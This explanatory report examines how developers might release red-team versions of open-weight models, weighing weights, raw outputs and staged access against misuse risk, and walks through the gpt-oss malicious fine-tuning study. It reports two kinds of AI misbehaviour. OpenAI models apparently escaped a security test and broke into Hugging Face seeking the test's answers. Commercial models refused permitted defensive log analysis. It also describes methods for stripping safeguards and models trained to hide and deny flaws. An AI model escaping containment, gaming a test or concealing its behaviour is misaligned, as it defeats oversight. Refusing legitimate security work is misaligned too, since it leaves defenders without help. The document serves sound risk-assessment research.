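# Releasing red-team versions of open-weight AI models: gated access, raw evaluation outputs, independent reproduction and staged release

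## Red-team models and the parts that can be released

A red-team model is a version of an AI model whose makers have deliberately removed its safeguards, or strengthened its dangerous skills, to measure how much harm an attacker could do with it. (In security work, a red team is the group that plays the attacker.) Many of these projects start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, because an attacker could do the same. After testing, the makers have to decide what to publish. Outsiders need some of the project's material to check a result, whether alarming or reassuring, but that material may also save an attacker work.

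### What a download contains

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of those two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips. The finished model is a file of about 61 gigabytes that runs on a single data-centre chip. Nearly all of the expense is in producing the file, and anyone who downloads it gets the result for free.

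"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights do not release their training code or data, and some attach licences that restrict use.

A commercial AI model usually has several safeguards to keep it from helping with harm. Some are built into the weights. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and can train the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards are separate software on the company's servers. One filter screens the user's prompt, another screens the answer, and a monitoring system looks for patterns of abuse so that staff can close an account. The downloaded weights include none of this software. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools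 trivial to disable, since the user decides which programs run. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss warns businesses that some of them will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its hosted service.

The inner safeguards are included in the released file, but anyone who has the weights can train them further. Designers of tamper-resistant models often report that their defences survive thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked those defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). They add that an attack of even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it resists harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though a model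 that never learned a subject can still use a textbook that the user pastes in.

### Why tests of the released model understate the risk

Developers commonly report how often a new model turns down harmful requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports a rate of 88.9% for the company's first open-weight model, counting both outright refusals and answers that redirect the conversation. This figure is useful to a firm that wants to use Beam for customer service, but it is very little help in judging what someone could do with the model after retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that the "one key flaw" of such evaluations is that they study the model as released.

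A refusal hides a model's ability. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it declined to answer, so a reader who took the score as a measure of its knowledge would have been badly misled. After OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals away and added further training in biology, the same model scored higher than the human experts.

The point can be put as an inequality. Let C(v) be the score of version v on some test of dangerous ability, and let V be the set of all versions that an attacker could make with his money, data and skill. He will use the best of them, so

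worst case = max C(v), over all v in V ≥ C(released version).

V includes the released version, since an attacker can always use the model unmodified. Its score is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, but the test doesn't show how much higher the worst case is.

A red-team model is one more member of V, so its score is also a lower bound, though usually a much better one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, agree that ordinary tests give only a lower bound, but they credit simulated tampering with "tighter upper bounds". Simulated tampering gives an upper bound only if the testers were at least as capable as the attacker and tried the modifications that work best. The score therefore depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put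 into getting a model to show its full ability. A high score proves that the danger is within reach, but an outsider can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the team didn't try very hard.

Such tests were rare for a long time. When Casper and colleagues surveyed developers' technical reports, they knew of only one open-weight model near the frontier, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile retraining before release.

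### Two kinds of red-team model

The simpler kind of red-team model just stops refusing requests. Researchers call it a helpful-only model because it complies with nearly all of them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines the related "pre-mitigation model" as one with no safety measures applied, which ideally reflects the model's full capabilities. According to the paper, training may never have produced a separate version without safety measures, in which case the developer has to make a helpful-only model for the tests. Outsiders who start from published weights nearly always have to do the same. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while keeping the model's performance on a general science test.

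The second, more ambitious kind of red-team model has had extra training in a dangerous field, such as biology or computer intrusion, with specialist data and tools. Wallace and colleagues use the term "malicious fine-tuning" for both kinds of training, in which researchers imitate what a capable attacker would do to a released model. In practice, the second kind tends to have its refusals removed too, since a model with new virology skills is of little use to a tester if it still refuses to discuss viruses.

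The difference matters a lot for release. A helpful-only model has roughly the same knowledge as its base model, the public model it was made from. Publishing it saves others the work of removing the refusals, which takes little effort. By Casper and colleagues' count, people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A model with extra training in a dangerous field may have abilities that no public model has, and these come partly from its training data. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have, but a novice who downloaded the finished weights would not need that expertise. Tse and colleagues make the same point about attackers in general. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and ordinary users who could never have done that work can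 then run it.

If a developer filtered the training data, removing the model's refusals produces a model that complies but lacks the filtered knowledge. Its low score would accurately reflect the risk from an attacker who only removed the refusals, but would greatly understate the risk from one who also restored the missing knowledge. Testing a filtered model properly therefore requires the second kind of red-team model, which is also riskier to publish.

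### What a project produces

A red-team project leaves researchers with model weights, training data and code, a description of what they did, test prompts, raw evaluation outputs and final scores. The raw evaluation outputs are the full record of a test, with the prompt, response, settings and grade for each item. The researchers can release each part to the public, share it with a few people or withhold it.

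| Part | What a checker could do with it | What a misuser could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rerun the tests, add new ones, try to draw out more ability | Use the model at once, or train it further |
| Training data | See which skills the team aimed at; look for test questions that leaked into training | Train a newer, stronger model on the same material; read any hazardous content directly |
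| Code | Find mistakes; repeat the training | Repeat the training with less skill than the original team needed |
| Description of method | Judge whether the effort matched that of a serious attacker | Learn which approaches work and skip the dead ends |
| Test prompts | Judge whether the questions measure real danger; put them to other models | Learn which steps experts regard as the hard ones |
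| Raw outputs | Regrade the answers; count refusals and technical failures that passed for inability | Read correct harmful answers without running a model at all |
| Scores | Compare them with other published results | Pick the most promising base model |

The danger of releasing a given part depends on the test. Raw outputs from a multiple-choice exam may be little more than a list of letters, while long answers about pathogens could amount to instructions for causing harm.

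As *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues for AI models in general, the benefits and risks of openness depend on the combination of components that a developer makes public. The base model of a red-team version is already public, so if a team withholds the red-team weights but publishes its data and working code, anyone who can pay for the computing can rebuild something close to the original. An incomplete release can also be too restrictive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that code which depends on an organisation's private libraries is largely unrunnable, and this stops honest scientists as well as attackers.

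They argue more broadly that making a model available is different from making it accessible. They estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines took at least eight H100 chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting is often easier, but publishing the weights of a very large red-team model may still help a university group less than it appears to, and the cost won't stop a well-funded attacker.

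### From fully closed to fully open

People often speak of open and closed models as if there were nothing in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels instead: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API is an interface through which a customer's program sends requests to a model on the provider's machines.) Bengio and colleagues use seven levels, in a table adapted from later work:

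1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can interact with the model.
2. Hosted access: users reach the model only through a particular application, such as a chatbot.
3. API access to the model.
4. API access to fine-tuning: customers can train the model further, but it stays on the provider's machines.
5. Open-weight: anyone can download the weights.
6. Weights, data and code available for download, with restrictions on use.
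7. Weights, data and code available for download, with no restrictions.

Both scales describe ordinary products and leave out an arrangement that matters a lot for red-team models, in which only approved applicants receive the weights. Tse and colleagues do list it, as "controlled download for approved users", together with structured access for vetted researchers and auditors. It is a form of gated access, which means access only for applicants who pass a check and accept conditions. Access can also be gated when the model stays on its owner's machines. Below, "hosted access" means any arrangement in which researchers use the model on those machines, through a web page or an API, without receiving the weights. Staged release, which Solaiman counted as a level, is better seen as movement along the scale, in which the developer releases more material or releases to more people, with a decision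 before each step.

A red-team project can also place different parts at different points on this scale. It could publish its scores, show its raw outputs to auditors and keep its weights on an internal server.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the critical line on the scale where the weights become publicly available. After that, a developer can no longer control the model by updating filters, monitoring use, revoking access or shutting it down. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, made it excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the company had found a comparable fault in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month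 from the hosting site Hugging Face, it could have published a correction but could not have made people install it.

A host can delete its copy of a model, which keeps out many casual misusers, as Bengio and colleagues note. Copies on private disks or other sites remain. Because a developer can't undo a release but can still publish withheld weights later, caution has some advantage. However, until the material comes out, other people have to take the result on trust, and by the time they can test it, the base model may be out of date.

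### Three questions for every option

Any method of releasing a red-team model should be judged first by what it lets outsiders verify. They might want to check that the team graded the answers correctly, that the questions measured real danger, or that the team drew out the model's full capabilities, and a release that settles one of these questions can leave the others open. The last, known as elicitation, is usually the hardest to verify, and it matters most when the evaluation finds little danger.

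The second is what a misuser gains beyond what he already has, namely the public base model, any stripped versions in circulation and his own skill. This difference is the marginal risk of the release. It will vary with the misuser. Weights that save an expert team a week of work might give a novice something he could never have made.

The third question is whether the makers can reverse the decision if the first two answers are wrong. They can switch off a hosted model, but they can't erase what users have already copied from it. They can ask an approved researcher to delete a file, but they will mostly have to trust that the researcher did so. They can't recall weights, recipes or transcripts once these are published.

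## Publishing the weights: scientific value and added misuse risk

Publishing the weights of a red-team model lets outsiders check more than any other single release does. Whether it is worth doing depends largely on how much it would help people who want to misuse the model. That is not obvious, because people have already published thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

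A team that has the weights can repeat every test in the makers' paper and add its own. It can also check the elicitation. If critics suspect that the makers stopped too early, they can continue the training and see whether the score rises. They don't need permission, can't lose access halfway through, and can run better tests on the same model two years later.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that no one can repeat the full training from the weights alone, without the training data and code. With the weights, an outsider could confirm that a red-team model scores 80% on a virology exam, but not that two people made it in a weekend. The second claim may matter more to someone judging the threat.

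Other research is impossible without the weights. Researchers who study a model's internals have to read, and sometimes alter, the intermediate calculations that turn a prompt into an answer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models that show emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad material makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The three were trained on such material in medicine, finance and sport. On 168 prompts from outside those fields, with eight answers to each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Anyone who can chat with the models could measure these rates, but researchers need the weights to find out whether the same internal mechanism (the "circuit" of the title) produces the behaviour in all three.

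Published models also save later teams from having to train their own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal activity before and after narrow training. Of the 33 narrowly trained models it covers, 13 came from other groups, including six that show emergent misalignment. For one experiment, the researchers needed a model that had picked up a preference for some object from training on number sequences. They used one with a preference for cats because it was the only openly available model that showed its preference reliably.

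### Flawed models that researchers released on purpose

Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted flaw a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Several groups have published such models for similar reasons.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. All the models deny the behaviour when asked directly. They are meant for testing auditing methods, which look for flaws in a model that aren't known in advance. The researchers wanted auditing to become a quantitative science that improves step by step, which requires different teams to try their tools on the same models. In their own trials, auditors found the flaw more easily when the model had learned it from synthetic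 documents than when it had learned it from demonstrations of the behaviour, which suggests that variety among the test models is important.

Before an earlier release, four teams competed to discover the hidden objective of a private model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. The organisers thought the exercise so useful that they rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta, and published the copy with its training data. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* argues that auditing research would progress faster if more such models were public. The AI developer Anthropic adds on its page about the release that the model withstands black-box red-teaming, meaning attempts to expose the flaw through conversation alone.

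These precedents are good evidence of scientific value, but they provide little evidence about misuse. Downloading a model that flatters its user or hides a bias toward a particular government doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A red-team model that answers questions about pathogens is useful to researchers for the same reasons as the auditing models, but it adds a misuse risk that they don't have.

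### Defenders who need a model that doesn't refuse

Another argument for openness comes from security work. A team building a filter for harmful answers needs harmful answers to test it on, and a model that refuses can't provide them. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in catching bad actors and in cybersecurity research. A counterterrorism researcher in the same piece suggested that police might use one to simulate attacks.

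The best-known case is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI help analyzing a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, which they say would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept credentials and attacker data inside the company.

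According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in a further report. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a security test and were looking for the answers to it. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies made contact. The blogger Simon Willison sees the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders.

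Hugging Face's experience is a strong argument for open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing red-team versions. The company doesn't mention removing anything from GLM-5.2, so the ordinary public release apparently complied with its requests. It also wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommended that defenders choose and vet a capable model before they need one. A defender whose chosen model refused would want a helpful-only version, but would seldom need one with extra training in attack.

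If the makers of a red-team model grant access by application, they will find it easier to approve a famous university than an unknown researcher in a country with no AI institute. Publishing the weights avoids this choice. Tse and colleagues list spreading influence more widely among the main benefits of open weights, along with the chance for poorer researchers to build on existing systems. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular free tool for removing refusals, goes much further. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". Unlike the narrower concern about vetting, his argument applies to any capability, including the most dangerous, and leaves out the people an attacker might harm.

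### Measuring what safeguard removal adds

To weigh these benefits against misuse, one needs some measure of how dangerous a model is. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, start from the idea that a model helps a misuser only if it knows the answer and is willing to give it. They multiply the two:

effective dangerous capability = test accuracy × compliance rate.

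The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice exam of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. As a precaution against refusals, the researchers counted whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable as its answer. To measure the compliance rate, they wrote a separate set of 1,111 harmful requests and had a second AI model judge whether each response complied. They would have preferred a single test made of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of none and thought that publishing one could itself be a serious security risk.

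The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards removed and the same model as released. The main comparison covers five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Multiplying the published figures for Llama in biology, with safeguards removed by brief retraining, gives the following:

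| Llama 3 model | Accuracy after removal | Compliance as released | Compliance after removal | Capability as released | Capability after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
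| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards left accuracy almost unchanged, so the safety training had suppressed the models' answers without removing their knowledge. Capability after removal rises with each step in model size. The gap between the released and modified versions mostly grows too. It dips at 70 billion parameters only because Meta's model of that size was unusually compliant before removal. Almost none of this is visible in the released versions' scores.

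The smallest Qwen model is an exception. As released, it complied with 74% of the harmful biology requests, and retraining lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.23 by making it less knowledgeable and less compliant. The largest Qwen model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.77.

The retraining also lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's quality score on harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70, although the loss was smaller in the largest model. A second removal method almost entirely avoided this loss and raised compliance in the 8-billion and 70-billion models to 98% or 99%, so the table understates what an attacker could get. The researchers couldn't apply this method successfully to the 405-billion model.

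The product is a rough measure of danger. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 0.25, because guessing among four letters is right a quarter of the time. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that their measure is too high if models handle dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. A multiple-choice exam also can't show whether a model could guide someone through weeks of laboratory work. The scores are best used to compare similar models.

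### The right comparison

The safety gap measures the effect of the safeguards. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know the marginal risk, so they should compare the red-team version with the best model a misuser could already use, whoever made it.

In an invented example, a red-team model has an accuracy of 0.70 and complies with 95% of harmful requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. A rival model with its safeguards removed is already public. It has an accuracy of 0.65 and the same compliance rate, so it scores about 0.618, and publishing the red-team model adds 0.047. The red-team model's own base model, with safeguards intact, complies with 3% of harmful requests and scores 0.021. Using it as the baseline would make the release seem to add 0.644, nearly fourteen times as much, because that comparison ignores the capability already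 available from the rival.

Tse and colleagues endorse this kind of comparison and say that a release adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible. They also observe that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models in general add compared with closed ones.

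The effect of the 0.047 improvement on the number of attacks depends on whether it helps with a step that was actually stopping people, so it does not mean 4.7% more attacks and might mean none. If a misuser's obstacle is growing a culture without killing it, a model that answers a few more exam questions won't get him past it, but a model that can diagnose a failed culture might, even if the two have the same score.

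A more awkward problem is that the baseline moves, because each published model becomes part of the comparison for the next one. If six successive releases each add 0.047 to the best public score, each looks minor, but together they raise it from 0.618 to 0.90. Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each release by itself. That seems right, though it leaves the last developer to release a model answerable for a total that others built up.

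### The cost of rebuilding

The baseline should also include models that nobody has made yet but that a misuser could easily make. He already has the base model, so withholding the finished version only means that he would have to repeat the makers' work.

Publishing the weights of a helpful-only model adds very little misuse risk. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the guardrails of Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and the modified model then discussed topics that the original had refused (article also published by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Weidmann told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, within 90 minutes of its release. If a laboratory makes a helpful-only Gemma for its own tests and withholds it, others can still quickly make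 their own.

Publishing the weights adds more misuse risk when a model was trained partly on scarce data, as the biology version of gpt-oss was. To reproduce such a model, a misuser would have to find the data and the expertise and pay for failed attempts. Most people who couldn't get the finished weights would probably go without.

Withholding the weights gives only temporary protection. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that open-weight models consistently trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months. As public models improve, an ordinary new one with its refusals removed may match last year's specialist. How long the protection lasts depends on how fast general models improve in the particular field, and on whether anyone else assembles the same data and publishes the result.

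### What is already public

Several groups have counted the models in circulation whose safeguards have been removed, and their totals differ. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, most compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site, and found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models as not for all audiences. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models. NPR reported over 6,000 models made with one popular removal technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

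The counts differ partly because the sources use different definitions, and a single model may appear as one original and nine copies. They are also uncertain. 10a Labs sorted its candidates with an AI model, and nobody measured how often it was wrong. Weidmann claims that people have made more than 3,500 models with his own tool and that these have been downloaded 13 million times. His figures are hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' data, which imply that about 1,500 new originals appeared in the four and a half months after the tool's release, only about half of them made with it. Repackaged copies might explain the difference. Still, all these sources put the total in the thousands, and those with figures over time show it growing. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals per month before Weidmann's tool came out in late 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards.

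The modified models vary in quality. 10a Labs reports that those in Sokhansanj's tests complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, well below the 95% in the example above. But a careful misuser would choose one of the most compliant models, so the average is a poor guide to the baseline.

There is much less evidence about actual harm. In the test the Financial Times ran with Alice, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The test shows that such models will respond to these requests, but not whether the help was any good or whether a search engine would have worked as well. NPR found anecdotal evidence. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool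 to another who wanted help with scam calls. Nobody can count all the cases of misuse, because these models run on private computers and some cases leave no trace.

10a Labs looked for indirect evidence of misuse in software. It identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious because they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The existence of these applications doesn't show that anyone has used them to commit a crime. Together, the 1,643 had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or an average of seven each, so most have probably attracted very little notice.

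Thousands of models that don't refuse requests are already public, which weakens the case against releasing another helpful-only model, and the case for it nearly as much. Security researchers can use the existing models, as can researchers studying how removing refusals changes a model's internals. The remaining benefit of a new release is that others can check a published claim using the specific model behind it.

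### Users who depend on ready-made versions

One reply is that rebuilding is easy only for people who know how, so a novice depends on someone else to publish a finished version.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't modify weights, and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can retrain or edit a model on a single machine with public software.
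- Professional teams have the engineering capacity for full retraining and for building a whole system around the model.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

The reply is about the first tier, where there is good evidence that convenience matters. New GitHub applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs points out that the rise began before the supply of stripped models jumped. It coincided with the maturing of Ollama, a service that lets people install and run a compressed model with one command. Of the applications' instruction files, 43% mention Ollama and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models, popular largely because Ollama offers it by default, powers 30% of the applications. People mostly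 use what is easy to install, so a polished, well-documented version from a respected laboratory might well attract users that an obscure one wouldn't.

But novices can already get thousands of ready-made versions of ordinary helpful-only models. Of those that 10a Labs catalogued, 41% have 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Weidmann's tool has also made the first two tiers less distinct, because it removes a model's refusals with a single command. Before late 2025, this took a working knowledge of how these models function inside. If a laboratory now published another version of a popular 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed, the release seems unlikely to give novices anything new.

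The case is less clear for a very large model. In Dombrowski and colleagues' biology results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scores about 0.73 with the more effective removal method, and the 70-billion-parameter one scores about 0.81. A novice would therefore gain something from the larger model, but would need much better hardware. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power and expertise. This could prove wrong if a company offered a stripped model as a paid online service. Venice.ai already does this with smaller models, one of which it commissioned from a well-known maker of uncensored versions.

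The argument that publication adds misuse risk is strongest for a model with new dangerous skills. Novices have no comparable model to use instead, and the skilled developers in the second tier can't easily make one because they lack the data. Publication would give every tier a model that only the top one or two could have built. Its makers also couldn't count on controlling where copies spread. Other people made roughly 1,800 repackaged copies of one publisher's 192 stripped models, and when another large distributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

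## Publishing the findings and keeping the weights private

The most cautious way to publish a red-team project is to write up the results and keep the modified model on an internal server. This gives someone who wants to misuse the model only some scores and an outline of the method, but other readers mostly have to take the conclusion on trust. This option is a convenient baseline because the more open ones add to it, for example by including the raw outputs or access to the model.

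The fullest example is OpenAI's gpt-oss study, published on August 5, 2025, the same day as the model. Its main finding was reassuring, and outsiders find reassuring findings the hardest to check.

### The question and the attacker

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in biology could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues set self-improvement aside because they thought the model was far from High in that field and would remain so after a little extra training.

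The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, good training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialist data, but without enough money to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such a group would be far more capable than the hobbyists who publish uncensored models, but less capable than a state or large company that could train its own. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which a real attacker probably wouldn't have.

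OpenAI made two specialised red-team versions of a near-final copy of the larger gpt-oss model, and a plain helpful-only version. The biology version received extra training on specialist problems, with access to a web browser. The cyber version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string.

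For comparison, they used three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology, they tested a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. In cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

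### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests itself. It built two of them, the long-form questions and the tacit-knowledge exam, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has experience with dangerous pathogens in national security work.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Biology version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers covering five stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; below o3; level with the three open rivals, within the margin of error |
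| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to people who have done the work | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two expert scores; one point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix the error in a published laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
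| TroubleshootingBench | The same kind of task, with protocols that experts wrote down from their own work and that aren't online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3; clearly above the open rivals |

The model did well at writing about biology but badly at working out why an experiment had failed. Its developers had noticed this early and added training data for that skill, but the model still did worse than the experts.

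Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over the released model to the loss of refusals and the use of a browser. The specialist training apparently contributed much less, so an attacker with a far smaller budget might have come close to the same scores. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't help.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, then ran four tests of its own, covering dangerous pathogens, basic molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and very rare expert knowledge. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the biology version generally better than R1 but less reliable and less thorough than o3.

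### Results in cybersecurity

The extra cyber training helped very little. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the cyber version came within 3 percentage points of o3, but its improvement over the unmodified gpt-oss was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers also tested models on five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, and every model scored 0% without hints.

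Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. The browser also helped little, since the model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too soon.

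They tried three other ways of drawing out more cyber ability, and none added more than four points. An attacker can also just keep trying, so they estimated how far persistence would get him with this formula:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1, and the lower it is, the less each further attempt adds. According to the formula fitted to the results, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. The researchers think that would be feasible for a well-funded group searching published code for weaknesses offline, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

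### How the findings fed the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The company released the ordinary model and kept the red-team versions private. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision, but don't claim that test scores could settle it.

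There are two arguments, with different weaknesses. The first, about absolute risk, is that the modified gpt-oss was mostly worse than o3, and o3 was below High, so gpt-oss was below High too. The comparison with o3 rests on published scores, but OpenAI rated o3 itself. OpenAI told METR, an AI evaluation group that reviewed the method, that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but METR (2025) reports that OpenAI did not share them. The margin may also have been narrow. In July 2025, weeks before the release, OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

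The other argument is that the release would add little marginal risk, because some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. An obvious objection is that the researchers gave gpt-oss expensive extra training and gave the other models none. They used prompting to get past the other models' refusals on the long-form questions, but they admit that their results underestimate the worst those models could do.

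Correcting this flaw would presumably strengthen the study's conclusion, because the rivals would have scored higher with the same training and gpt-oss would have added even less. The flaw matters more to anyone who wants to know how dangerous the existing open-weight models were, because the study gives only a lower bound on that danger.

For the argument about marginal risk, the timing of the comparisons matters more than the missing training. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, the strongest open-weight model available when its work began, and found gpt-oss better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out later, and OpenAI tested them itself. OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art depends on these internal comparisons. SecureBio's results alone would support a less reassuring conclusion, that the modified gpt-oss beat the best open model SecureBio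 had tested.

### Claims a reader can check

The ordinary gpt-oss and the three open rivals are public, so other people can test some of the study's claims directly. How much of it they can check depends on the model and on the test:

- Anyone with suitable hardware can check how the released gpt-oss handles dangerous requests, and how it and its rivals score on public tests.
- Readers can partly check the difficulty of the tests. The capture-the-flag challenges came from public competitions and ProtocolQA began as a public dataset, but OpenAI chose the challenges and rewrote the ProtocolQA questions. It has not published the tacit-knowledge exam.
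- Readers have to trust OpenAI on every score of the biology and cyber versions, on how hard the team tried, on the scores of the helpful-only o3, and on where the line for High lies.

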